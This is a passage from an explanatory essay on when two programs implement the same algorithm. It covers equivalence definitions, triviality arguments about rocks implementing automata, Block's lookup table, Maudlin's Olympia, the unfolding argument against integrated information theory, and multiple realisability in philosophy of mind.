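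The second program has N processes, one for each slot, and each process alternately fills and empties its own slot. Instead of sharing two counters, each process has an arrival bit, which it flips when it fills the slot, and a departure bit, which it flips when it empties the slot. With four slots, the arrival bits go from 0000 to 1000, 1100, 1110, 1111, 0111 and so on. The next slot to receive a value is always the first one whose arrival bit hasn't flipped in the current round.

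To prove that the programs were equivalent, Lamport added each program's variables to the other as a running record, then showed that the two enlarged programs behaved identically. Lamport sees processes as an artefact of how someone writes an algorithm down. The difference between two processes and four is, in his words, "no more fundamental" than the difference between 2 + 2 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

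*Equivalence Is In The Eye Of The Beholder* (Gurevich and Huggins, 1997) gives its own proof that the programs run in lock-step, but argues that they still differ for some purposes. The counters in the two-process version keep growing, so they could eventually exceed the memory of a small computer, while the N-process version needs only single bits. The two-process version shares N + 2 memory locations between processes, and the N-process version shares 2N. On a system that charged for shared locations, the N-process version would therefore cost more to run with a large buffer.

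Gurevich and Huggins list four reasonable definitions of equivalence:

1. The programs give the same output for the same input.
2. They also have the same time complexity, meaning roughly that their running times grow in the same way as the input gets larger.
3. They give the same output and take exactly the same amount of time.
4. No observer can detect any difference while they run.

The ring buffers meet the third definition, but not the fourth if the observer can see memory use.

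The two papers don't really disagree about the programs. Lamport's proof treats the counters p and g as hidden variables, so it ignores how large they get. But their size mattered to Lamport too. He points out that changing to N processes reduces the internal state of each process from an unlimited number to three bits, so automatic checkers can handle a system that would otherwise have infinitely many states.

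### The case against a single definition

Programmers often say that two programs use the same algorithm, and they usually mean that the programs share more than their outputs, though their text may differ. The logician Richard Shore asked for an exact definition of this idea, though he suspected that it was "pie-in-the-sky". Blass and colleagues argue that no such definition exists.

One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. The usual modern version divides the larger number by the smaller, replaces the larger with the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is 0. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until they are equal: (48, 18), (30, 18), (12, 18), (12, 6), (6, 6).

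The subtraction version is slower, but a child who hasn't learned to divide could use it. Most mathematicians would still call both versions the Euclidean algorithm. They also use that name for a third version, which replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number. Since 48 is 6 away from 54 (3 × 18), this version gets to 6 in one step and skips 12. Its runs may share only their first and last states with those of the ordinary division version.

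Comparing low-level code would not settle whether two programs implement the same algorithm. On a simple machine that represents numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, so the division and subtraction versions can become the same program. Blass and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to tell from such a program which algorithm it implements.

They also argue that sameness depends on what someone wants to do with the algorithm. Suppose program Q converts one text into another, and program P then processes the result. We could run Q once and store its whole output for P, or store nothing and run Q again whenever P needs another character. In the case they describe, the first method takes time proportional to the length of the input but may need a lot of memory. The second needs very little memory, but its running time generally grows with the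 square of the length. On a small device, these are importantly different algorithms, but someone with plenty of time and memory might consider the difference a detail. A mathematician who wants to extend Euclid's algorithm to other objects will care most about the underlying idea that each division leaves a remainder smaller than the divisor.

Any relation that sorts programs into separate algorithms has to be *transitive*, meaning that if P is the same as Q, and Q is the same as R, then P must be the same as R. Blass and colleagues describe chains of programs in which this seems to fail, even for one person with one purpose.

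One chain of small changes comes from how Blass alphabetizes exam papers. *Insertion sort* takes the papers one at a time and puts each where it belongs among those already sorted. *Mergesort* starts with single papers, merges them into sorted pairs, merges the pairs into sorted fours, and so on. Blass combines the two, sorting small stacks by insertion and then merging the stacks. Blass chooses the stack size for convenience, and making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to create a new algorithm. But stacks of one paper give mergesort, and a single stack of all the papers gives insertion sort. Enough small changes in stack size therefore turn one textbook algorithm into another.

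Two of their other chains work similarly. Programmers often use quicksort, a fast sorting method, until the remaining groups are small, and then finish with insertion sort. Raising the size at which they switch eventually turns the program into insertion sort. In the tree of 63 values, a program can read the first k values in advance and then follow the branches as before. As k goes from 1 to 63, the program that follows a single path gradually becomes the one that reads everything.

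We can make a chain like this from C to D. Suppose a program looks up the answer if x is less than k, and otherwise squares x twice. On inputs from 0 to 9, it always calculates the answer when k is 0 and always looks it up when k is 10. Increasing k by 1 adds only one stored number.

These chains resemble the puzzle about a heap of sand, which still seems to be a heap after we remove one grain. They are good evidence that "the same algorithm" is vague, and that any exact definition must draw a line where ordinary usage doesn't. But they don't affect standards such as bisimulation, which are exact because they specify what has to match.

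### Exact definitions

Several researchers have nevertheless defined algorithms exactly. In *On Algorithmic Equivalence of Instruction Sequences for Computing Bit String Functions*, Bergstra and Middelburg (2014) reply to Blass and colleagues that people are bound to disagree about sameness without a precise definition, so their disagreement is weak evidence against having one. They suggest that programs can express the same algorithm to different degrees, and that several exact relations may be worth studying even if none fully captures the ordinary idea of sameness.

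Their own definition covers very simple programs that read and set individual bits. Two of these programs express the same algorithm if a series of the following changes leads from one to the other:

- replacing a program with one that behaves identically when it runs
- exchanging the roles of 0 and 1 in a bit used for intermediate results
- renumbering the bits used for intermediate results
- exchanging two consecutive instructions whose order never matters

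Programs that are equivalent in this sense compute the same function in the same number of steps. Bergstra and Middelburg extend the definition to languages with loops and find that programs for long multiplication with and without loops express the same algorithm. By similar reasoning, A with n fixed at 4 would express the same algorithm as B, while C would express a different one because it takes fewer steps.

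Bergstra and Middelburg also tried a coarser relation, under which programs are equivalent if they leave the same record of operations for every possible input. They decided it was too coarse after considering a program that tests whether its input satisfies a logical formula, and outputs 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If no input can satisfy the formula, changing the 1 to a 0 has no effect on any run, so the relation treats the original and changed programs as equivalent. But Bergstra and Middelburg consider it "inconceivable" that the two programs express the same algorithm, because an algorithm can include instructions for cases that never occur.

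*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2010) defines an algorithm as the set of all programs that express it, much as mathematicians can define a fraction as the set of all ways to write it, such as 3/5 and 6/10. The definition covers only programs for *primitive recursive* functions. These programs combine very simple operations, and the number of passes through each loop is fixed before the loop starts. Yanofsky gives rules for when two programs are essentially the same. For example, it doesn't matter which of two unrelated tasks comes first, or whether they share a loop or have one each. Another rule lets a programmer move one pass of a loop outside it. Applying this rule four times to A with n = 4 gives B.

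Yanofsky calls the choice of rules subjective. At one extreme, every program is a separate algorithm, and at the other, all programs that compute the same function are the same algorithm. Any reasonable set of rules falls in between. A follow-up paper, *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010), calls the original rules "a single tentative answer".

Moschovakis claims in *On founding the theory of algorithms* that a mathematical object can faithfully represent an algorithm independently of any program. Suppose we write mergesort in Pascal, C and Lisp, and compile each version for the same processor. We get three different machine procedures, and we have no more reason to call one of them *the* mergesort algorithm than either of the others. It is more natural to say that all three implement the algorithm, which makes sense only if the algorithm is something separate from them.

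Moschovakis represents an algorithm as a *recursor*, which consists of a collection of partial solutions, a rule for extending them and a way to read off the result. In mergesort, a partial solution is an incomplete sorting function. At first it covers only lists with at most one item, and each application of the rule extends it to longer lists. Two recursors represent the same algorithm if their partial solutions correspond one to one, in a way that preserves their order, the rule and the results. Moschovakis also defines exactly what it means for a machine procedure to implement a recursor.

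This definition draws very fine distinctions. Under it, "First add 2 + 2, and then do A" is a different algorithm from A, although a compiler would delete the useless addition. Moschovakis acknowledges that many optimisations change the algorithm in this sense, and that researchers will often need coarser relations. He considers this mostly an advantage, because it forces them to specify what stays the same. Algorithms in his theory also depend on which basic operations we take as given, so the division and subtraction versions of Euclid's method would presumably be different algorithms.

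Bergstra and Middelburg, like Yanofsky, admit that their definitions don't fully match the ordinary idea of an algorithm, so the work of all three is compatible with Blass and colleagues' conclusion. Moschovakis conflicts with it more directly. But a definition that separates A from "add 2 + 2, and then do A" is stricter than most programmers would be in practice.

Researchers need a definition of "the same algorithm" if they want to claim that two neural networks work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, report that defining algorithms without choosing a level of abstraction leads to "pathological" equivalences. They therefore compare "interpretations", or descriptions of an algorithm at a chosen level. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

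Nobody can examine every such network, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from a sample. They make variants of one network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They check whether the original's activations are more like those of its variants than those of the other network. A score near 1 means the comparison can't distinguish the two networks.

One test of the method used networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The test covered six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 networks for each. Networks that used the same procedure had high similarity scores. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, but only 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. These results fit the idea that sameness comes in degrees, although similar activations are only indirect evidence of a similar algorithm.

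### Strong equivalence in psychology

Psychologists face a version of this problem when they build a computer model of how people think, because the model may give the same answers as people but reach them in a different way. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called a model *weakly equivalent* to a person if it gives the same answers. It is *strongly equivalent* if it also uses the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations.

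Pylyshyn called the system that provides these basic operations the *functional architecture*. It determines what counts as a single step, much as Moschovakis's given operations do. Working out 3⁴ with program A takes four steps if multiplication is a basic operation for the person doing it, and many more if they have to multiply by repeated addition. To identify the basic operations, Pylyshyn proposed looking for processes that people's beliefs and goals can't directly alter. If learning a new fact changes how a process works in a way that makes sense given that fact, the process probably isn't basic.

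Response times provide some of the evidence for strong equivalence. If people calculate powers by repeated multiplication, they should take longer with larger exponents. If they remember the answers, the exponent should make much less difference. But timing alone can't identify the algorithm, because a different algorithm on a different architecture could produce the same pattern, so psychologists also look at people's errors and their reports of intermediate steps. We replaced an intermediate result in the power programs with one from another problem, but psychologists usually can't do that with a person.

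## Whether a stored answer still carries out the computation

Program E returns the constant 81. It does no arithmetic when it runs, because a compiler has already calculated 3⁴ and stored the result. Whether E still computes 3⁴ depends on what a physical system has to do to implement a computation, and some philosophers have argued that it has to do almost nothing.

### A rock that runs every program

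In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton. A *finite-state automaton* is a simple model of a computer, consisting of a list of possible states and a rule for which state comes next. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument for an object such as a rock, observed from 12:00 to 12:07:

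1. The rock's complete physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep altering it slightly.
2. Divide the period into seven minutes. Let s₁ be the set of all physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second, and so on up to s₇.
3. Choose an automaton, such as one that switches back and forth between ON and OFF.
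4. Count the rock as ON whenever its state is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and as OFF whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.

The rock then goes through ON, OFF, ON, OFF, ON, OFF, ON, just as the automaton does. We could also make it "run" program A on 3 and 4 by pairing s₁ to s₅ with the successive values of r: 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81. John Searle made a similar argument, in which a wall, under the right interpretation, runs the word processor Wordstar.

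Philosophers call these *triviality arguments*. If they are right, E computes 3⁴, but so does everything else. And if running the right program were enough to have a mind, a rock would have one. Putnam took this as a reason to reject the theory that minds are programs.

### What the system would have done

Chalmers objects that an automaton's rule covers more than one run. "OFF follows ON" means that the system would go to OFF however it came to be ON. If a cloud had passed over the rock at 12:03, the rock's next state might have been outside all seven sets. An automaton may also have states that it doesn't visit on this run, and Putnam's method doesn't pair these with any state of the rock. Some critics object instead that Putnam's groupings of states are unnatural, but Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection because there seems to be no objective way to separate natural groupings from unnatural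 ones.

*Counterfactuals* are claims about what would have happened. Chalmers requires them to hold for every state and transition of the automaton that a system implements, and the rock doesn't meet this requirement.

Putnam's argument works if we add the assumption that the object contains a clock, which steps through its states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the other dial settings supply physical states to pair with the unvisited states of the automaton. Chalmers proves that any such object implements every automaton that takes no input. But these automata are very simple, because their states follow one another in a fixed order.

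An automaton that takes inputs can branch, so its implementation has to respond correctly to every input it might have received. This requirement still leaves a loophole. One machine might always output 0, while another checks whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, we can pair its records with the prime checker's internal states, and the pairing will hold for every input the machine might have received.

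Chalmers closes most of this loophole by dividing each state into separate parts. The state of program A, for example, consists of x, n, r and the loop's counter. A physical system that implements program A must have a different region for each part, and must go to the correct next state from every combination of values, including combinations that no normal run produces, such as x = 3 with r = 4. The interchange interventions we used to compare the power programs therefore also test whether a system implements a program.

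An object could still pass if each part stored a record of the whole previous state. An object with three parts would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers doesn't think such an object should count as carrying out the computation, but he leaves open what extra condition would exclude it.

Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies to Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time any open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton running on one input. Chalmers can grant this and still deny that matching one run amounts to implementing the automaton. He and Bishop disagree about whether things that never happen can affect what a system is doing now.

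### The constant and the table

By Chalmers's standard, program E does not compute powers, because it would still have returned 81 if someone had wanted 2⁴. E implements a constant function, which gives the same result as the power function for 3⁴.

Program D, the lookup table, returns the right fourth power for any x from 0 to 9, so it implements that function on that domain. But it has no variable r, and nothing in it corresponds to x² or x³, so it doesn't implement the algorithm of A, B or C. Someone did the multiplications when filling in the table, and D only retrieves the results.

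Chalmers notes that a giant tree of stored outputs, with a branch for every sequence of inputs, might implement an automaton whose states have no parts, because each point in the tree can stand for a state. The tree does not implement an automaton whose states have parts that can vary independently.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a much larger table to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

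People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations by teletype is finite. A team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one party's contributions are sensible, and store the list in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine repeats the search with all three sentences, and so on. It would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand.

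This machine passes the counterfactual test for inputs and outputs, as program D does. The test therefore can't distinguish a system that works out its answers from one that looks them up. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are poor evidence of that person's intelligence because the grandmasters came up with them.

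One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimates that there are about 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, so a conversation of 100 sentences could go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every possible case, so the machine only has to be conceivable to refute it.

A better version of the objection uses the table's size to amend the definition of intelligence, making it the capacity to respond sensibly without resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. This excludes the table, but Block points out that the new condition concerns what happens inside the machine, so the objection concedes the main point. Block also doubts that the condition would work, since human thinking may only postpone such growth.

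Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, so we needn't consider its internal processes. If so, the table is not a case of intelligent behaviour without intelligence. For the power programs, at least, behaviour can't show whether a stored answer still carries out the computation, because C and D give identical answers on all ten inputs.

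### Maudlin's Olympia

Block's table has none of the intermediate steps of a conversation. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, describes a machine that goes through all the right steps, but by replaying a recording. Maudlin uses it to argue that three claims can't all be true:

- A conscious state depends only on the physical activity going on at the time, so an object that does not interact with the system makes no difference to it.
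- Running a certain program on a certain input is enough to produce a given conscious state.
- A system can be conscious only if it is carrying out a nontrivial computation.

The construction starts with an ordinary computer, Klara, that runs the program. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, in which a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0.

1. Run Klara once on the chosen input and record which troughs it visits, in what order, and whether it fills or empties them.
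2. Rearrange the troughs into that order. If Klara visits a trough twice, put a trough in both places and connect them with a pipe, so that they always have the same water level.
3. Build an arm that moves along the row and fills or empties the troughs exactly as Klara did.
4. Give each trough a float that will move only if the water level differs from the recording.
5. Attach each float by a chain to a copy of Klara, which a wooden block holds in the state Klara had reached at that point. If the float moves, it pulls out the block, the arm stops and the copy takes over.

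The arm alone does the same thing whatever is in the troughs, so Maudlin says it computes at most a constant function. The complete machine, Olympia, responds correctly to any input. But on the recorded input, only the arm operates, and all the copies of Klara stand still.

Maudlin then imagines a thin piece of metal hung between the gears of each copy, without touching them. The recorded run goes exactly as before, but the copies would jam if a float released them, so Olympia no longer runs the program. By the second claim, Olympia was conscious before the change, and by the third, it isn't conscious afterwards. But by the first claim, the metal can't have made a difference, because it touched nothing. Maudlin rejects the second claim and concludes that running a program is not sufficient for having a mind, though it may still be necessary.

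We can write a power program along the same lines:

```
RECORD = [1, 3, 9, 27, 81]
def replay(x, n):
    r = 1
    for i in range(n):
        if i < 4 and x == 3 and r == RECORD[i]:
            r = RECORD[i + 1]
        else:
            r = r * x
    return r
```

Given 3 and 4, this program copies 3, 9, 27 and 81 from its record and never multiplies. It is also right for every other input that A accepts. If we change 9 to 4 halfway through, r no longer matches the record, so the program starts multiplying and returns 36, as A does. To tell the two apart, we have to edit the code. If we change the multiplication to an addition, A returns 13 for 3 and 4, while `replay` still returns 81. (The comparison with Olympia isn't perfect, because `replay` actively checks its record at every step, whereas Olympia's floats stay still.)

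`replay` therefore meets Chalmers's conditions for implementing the loop, although it does none of the loop's arithmetic on this input. Chalmers also considers extra conditions, one of which requires the same kind of mechanism to produce every instance of a transition. That condition would probably exclude `replay`, which has two ways of getting from one value of r to the next.

Klein (2019) relates Maudlin's argument to the triviality arguments through counterfactuals. Chalmers uses them to avoid the conclusion that rocks run every program, and in Maudlin's argument they depend on machinery that does nothing. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) responds to Maudlin by denying that Olympia computes, arguing that the input to a computation must be an active cause of what happens. Olympia's arm moves as it does because of how someone built it, and the water levels play no active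 part.

Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations* (1993), applies Maudlin's reasoning to a machine that can multiply any two numbers but only receives pairs that include zero. It always outputs 0, so the parts that would handle other products never move. We could say, as Maudlin does of Olympia, that these parts make no difference to what happens, yet the machine can't multiply without them. Hardcastle doubts anyone would conclude that a computational theory of multiplication is impossible. Instead, we should distinguish a particular calculation, which depends only on what happens while it takes place, from running a program, which also depends on what would happen with other inputs.

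This distinction works well for arithmetic. On the recorded input, `replay` runs a general power program without carrying out the multiplications it usually performs. The distinction is harder to accept when Hardcastle applies it to minds. Hardcastle accepts that the arm alone would have the conscious state during the recorded run, and that if wind briefly blew leaves into the pattern of someone's brain state, the leaves would have a conscious state too. Anyone who finds these consequences unacceptable needs a different answer to Maudlin's argument.

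### The unfolding argument

In the simple neural network described earlier, activations move only from one layer to the next. Such a network is *feedforward*. A *recurrent* network feeds some of its activations back into itself, so the same units act again at the next step. If hₜ is the list of their activations after step t, and xₜ is the input at that step, a simple recurrent network computes

hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b).

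W and U are tables of weights, and b and f are the offsets and the fixed rule, as before. If the network runs for T steps, we can write them out:

h₁ = f(W h₀ + U x₁ + b)
h₂ = f(W h₁ + U x₂ + b)
…
h_T = f(W h_(T−1) + U x_T + b)

To unroll the loop in a recurrent network that runs for T steps, we build a separate layer of units for each step, with the same weights in every layer, and pass each layer's result to the next. The new network has no feedback, but its output is the same as the recurrent network's after T steps. A recurrent network of n units becomes a feedforward network of n(T + 1) units, including those that hold the starting values, so 100 units running for 10 steps become 1,100. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) adds that the unrolled network is a special case of a deep feedforward network, whose layers don't have to share weights.

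Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use this kind of equivalence against theories that identify consciousness with a particular causal structure. Their main target is *integrated information theory* (IIT), which measures consciousness by a number φ, calculated from how the parts of a system affect one another. φ is always zero in a feedforward network and always above zero in a recurrent one. Their argument has four premises:

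1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in the case of consciousness are based on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems without measuring their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some internal measurement indicates consciousness, because that is what they are trying to find out.

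They conclude that these theories are either false if unfolded networks can be conscious, or untestable if the theories' defenders insist that unfolded networks are not conscious. For example, if a surgeon replaced the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain, the person would say all the same things about what they heard.

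The second premise is broader than the unrolling shown above. Doerig and colleagues rely on theorems showing that feedforward networks can approximate any input-output function as closely as we like, so the substitute doesn't have to contain any of the original's steps. It could be more like program D than program B. They can also go the other way and raise φ by inserting a high-φ device into a feedforward network and adding layers that undo its effect, though a compiler would remove both as useless code.

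Exact unrolling changes much less than Block's table or Olympia does. Every hₜ still exists and still produces the next one by the same rule. If we replace h₂ with its value from another run, both networks then produce the same output, just as A and B both gave 36. But an edit to one layer now affects one step rather than all of them, and the network can't continue past step T. It also has a different region for each step, so, read strictly, Chalmers's requirement that each part of a state have its own region rules it out. Chalmers admits that the requirement may be too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory while running a program.

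Defenders of IIT had already accepted that the two kinds of network can behave identically. In *Consciousness* (2014), Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch wrote that a feedforward network that copied a human brain's behaviour would have zero φ and be a "perfect" zombie, which acts like us but experiences nothing. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a later published defence of IIT argued that researchers may use what they know about humans' internal structure when judging whether another system is conscious. It also objected that the unfolding argument assumes a behaviourist or functionalist view from the start.

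Under integrated information theory, a recurrent system and its feedforward equivalent can have different values of φ even when neither is more efficient. Feedforward versions usually need many more units, and Doerig and colleagues suggest that brains are recurrent because they have to fit inside a skull. But *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) describes special cases in which the feedforward version has the same number of states, with the same transitions between them.

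In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply that if consciousness has no effect on anything measurable, we can't trust people's reports of their own experience. IIT's basic principles rest on such experience, so accepting the theory would undermine those principles.

This dispute depends largely on the fourth premise, because internal measurements can easily tell the networks apart. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a recurrent network of four units, which had a φ of 0.28 bits, with a feedforward chain that had a φ of zero. The units were noisy, but after two steps the probability of each output was exactly the same in both systems for every starting state, so no number of experiments on those inputs and outputs could distinguish them. Recording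 one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four gave the same odds after about four. He, Wu and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone can't show which implementation a system has, but that recordings and interventions inside it can.

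## Multiple realisability and the objections to it

In 1967, Hilary Putnam suggested that creatures with different brains might be in the same mental state, just as computers built from different parts can be in the same computational state. Philosophers call this *multiple realisability*, the thesis that different lower-level kinds can realise one higher-level kind. Memory is a common example. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, humans have memories because of a brain structure called the hippocampus, and bees because of very different structures called mushroom bodies.

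Multiple *realisation* means that different realisers actually exist, while multiple *realisability* only requires that they could exist. Program B, the unrolled power program, can run on the phones and desktop computers we already have, so it is multiply realised. Probably nobody has built a Tinkertoy machine that computes fourth powers, but someone could.

Philosophers disagree about whether we need evidence to claim that creatures with very different brains could share our mental states. Polger and Shapiro, in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, quote Richard Fumerton, who thinks that watching enough *Star Trek* is sufficient to show that they could. Polger and Shapiro reply that we need evidence to choose between theories of the mind, and that this applies equally to what the theories imply about possible minds.

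### Putnam's octopus

In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam argues against the *identity theory*, which held that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, much as water is H₂O. To account for pain, he says, the theory's defenders would have to find a physical and chemical state that occurs in every animal in pain, including mammals, reptiles and octopuses, and in any extraterrestrials that feel pain. It would also have to be impossible for that state to occur in a creature unable to feel pain.

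Putnam admits that pain might be the same physical state in every species. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved from different kinds of cells but have nearly identical structures, so evolution might have converged on one state for pain too. But the identity theory covers every mental state, so a single counterexample would refute it. Hunger would be one if it were a different physical state in mammals and octopuses. Putnam thinks it overwhelmingly probable that we could find a counterexample.

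The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Different physical kinds can realise at least some mental kinds.
2. If different physical kinds can realise a mental kind, it can't be identical to any one of them.
3. Therefore, at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

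Putnam proposed that pain is a state of an automaton instead. A table specifies, for each state and each set of sensory inputs, how likely the automaton is to go into each other state and to produce each output. The table doesn't mention what the automaton is made of. We recognise hungry or thirsty animals by their behaviour, and Putnam argued that similar behaviour is much better evidence of a similar table than of similar physical details. This proposal was an early version of *functionalism*, which defines mental states by their causes, their effects and their relations to one another. (The same paper also remarks that everything is an automaton of this kind under some description, which is close to the later argument about rocks.)

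### Different hardware and different algorithms

People use "multiple realisability" for two different claims. One is that different hardware can run the same algorithm, as when program B runs on two types of processor. The other is that different algorithms can compute the same function, even on the same hardware. For example, programs B (unrolled) and C (squaring) compute the same function, as do C and D (the lookup table) for x from 0 to 9.

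The loop, A, is harder to classify. Whether it shares an algorithm with B for n = 4 depends on whether we compare only their intermediate results or also how their parts are arranged.

Functionalists can easily accept that hardware varies, because their theory predicts it. Variation in algorithms is more of a problem for them. If hunger is a state in one particular table, then an animal that produces the same behaviour using a different table isn't hungry. Putnam himself later made this objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1988 that mental kinds are "computationally" as well as "compositionally" plastic, meaning that two systems can share a mental state even if they are in different computational states.

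### Fodor's bridge laws

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from identity to reduction. The special sciences are all the sciences except basic physics, and many philosophers expected their laws to turn out to be consequences of physical laws. Suppose a law of economics says that situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂. On the account of reduction that Fodor criticised, reducing it to physics takes three more laws:

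S₁ ↔ P₁
S₂ ↔ P₂
P₁ → P₂

The first two are *bridge laws*, which match each economic kind with a physical kind. The third is a law of physics.

Fodor's example is Gresham's law, often summarised as "bad money drives out good". If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other. The law is about monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signing a cheque. A bridge law would have to list every physical form that money could take: something is a monetary exchange if and only if it is P₁ or P₂ or P₃, and so on.

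We could call this long list a single physical kind, but Fodor denies that physics has any laws about it, because joining two laws with "or" doesn't produce a third. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and another that friction causes heat, but Fodor doesn't think it is also a law that sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrates or heat.

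Fodor still held that every monetary exchange is a physical event. Individual instances of a type are called *tokens*, so the numerals 1 1 2 are three tokens of two types. Each token exchange can be a physical event even if exchanges as a type don't match any physical type. Similarly, every run of a fourth-power program is a physical process, but electronics has no laws about fourth-power programs as such.

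This also explains how laws outside physics can have exceptions. One of the physical forms of S₁ may fail to produce any form of S₂, even though no physical law is broken. For example, a program that computes powers but can't store numbers larger than 127 will fail on 4⁴, which is 256. To explain that failure, we have to look at how the machine stores numbers.

Fodor's conclusion is narrow, because he thought scientists could explain the physical mechanisms by which events follow the laws of the special sciences without finding matching kinds. He took this to be the main point of reduction. In 1979 the philosopher Robert Richardson objected that the standard theory of reduction never needed two-way bridge laws. It is enough if each physical form guarantees the higher-level kind, as paying with a dollar bill guarantees a monetary exchange. But one-way laws are not enough for the identity theory,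 because identity holds in both directions.

### The emergency call

Zenon Pylyshyn, whose test for strong equivalence we discussed earlier, used multiple realisability to argue that purely physical explanations miss something. If a pedestrian in the United States sees a car accident, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1, we can be almost certain that the next digit will be another 1, because 911 is the emergency number. This prediction depends on what the pedestrian saw, knows and wants to do.

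A physiological explanation would follow one series of events in the pedestrian's nerves and muscles. But people can learn the emergency number and find out about an accident in many ways, and they can press the buttons with different fingers. These cases may have little in common physiologically, so describing each in physiological terms would miss the generalisation that covers them all.

Patricia Churchland replied that the lower-level sciences can develop their own functional theories. Different brains may have something in common that neuroscientists can describe at a level between the physiology of single neurons and the psychology of emergencies.

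Elliott Sober (1999) questioned whether the more general explanation is better. It covers more cases, but the lower-level one gives more detail about each, and Sober thinks science has no objective rule for choosing between breadth and depth. A record of the values 3, 9, 27 and 81 explains how program B got its answer. The description "it computes fourth powers" also covers C and D, but it doesn't explain why B takes longer than C.

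Sober also argued that defenders of multiple realisability are committed to a modest form of reductionism. They assume that a system's physical properties determine its higher-level properties, and Sober thinks this commits them to the view that physical effects have only physical causes. If so, physics is the only science that can in principle causally explain every physical event, including the movement of the pedestrian's finger. This is compatible with Pylyshyn's example, because a complete explanation of each call could still leave out what the calls have in common.

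### Identities for one kind of creature

David Lewis rejected the premise that a mental kind with several realisers can't be identical to any of them. In a 1969 review of Putnam's paper, he compared pain to a winning lottery number. The claims that there is only one winning number, that it is 03, and that it is 61 are consistent if 03 won this week and 61 won last week. Similarly, pain could be one physical state in humans and another in octopuses. Lewis's summary of the review in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis* adds that the physical state may even differ between individuals.

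Lewis (1994) gives the reasoning behind such identities in *Reduction of Mind*. In our everyday understanding of the mind, pain is by definition whatever state has certain typical causes and effects. If scientists discover that a particular pattern of neural activity has those causes and effects in humans, then pain in humans is that pattern.

Scientists already accept identities like this for temperature. In a gas, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. The physical description is different for a solid, whose molecules can only vibrate in place, and different again for a plasma. Even a vacuum can have a temperature. Philosophers of science still treat temperature as a textbook example of successful reduction.

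The power programs have local identities too, since x² is a value of r in B but a value of y in C. Neither identity applies to every program, but we needed both to carry out the interchange interventions.

Critics reply that the identities may have to become extremely local, because the brain changes with development, learning and injury. The philosopher Terence Horgan suggested that a mental state might have very different realisers even in one person at one moment. If each identity covers only one brain at one time, psychologists can't use the identities to generalise about people.

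Kim (1992) gives two answers in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*. First, neuroscientists look for the neural basis of mental states across a whole species, and their research would make little sense if people's brains differed hugely in relevant ways. Second, even if they did, the research might stop being worthwhile, but each person's psychology would still depend on that person's neurobiology and be reducible to it.

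Ned Block objected that local identities don't tell us what the pains of dogs and people have in common. Kim replied that these pains have the same pattern of causes and effects. Functionalists can't ask for more than this, because it is how they define pain.

### Kim's jade

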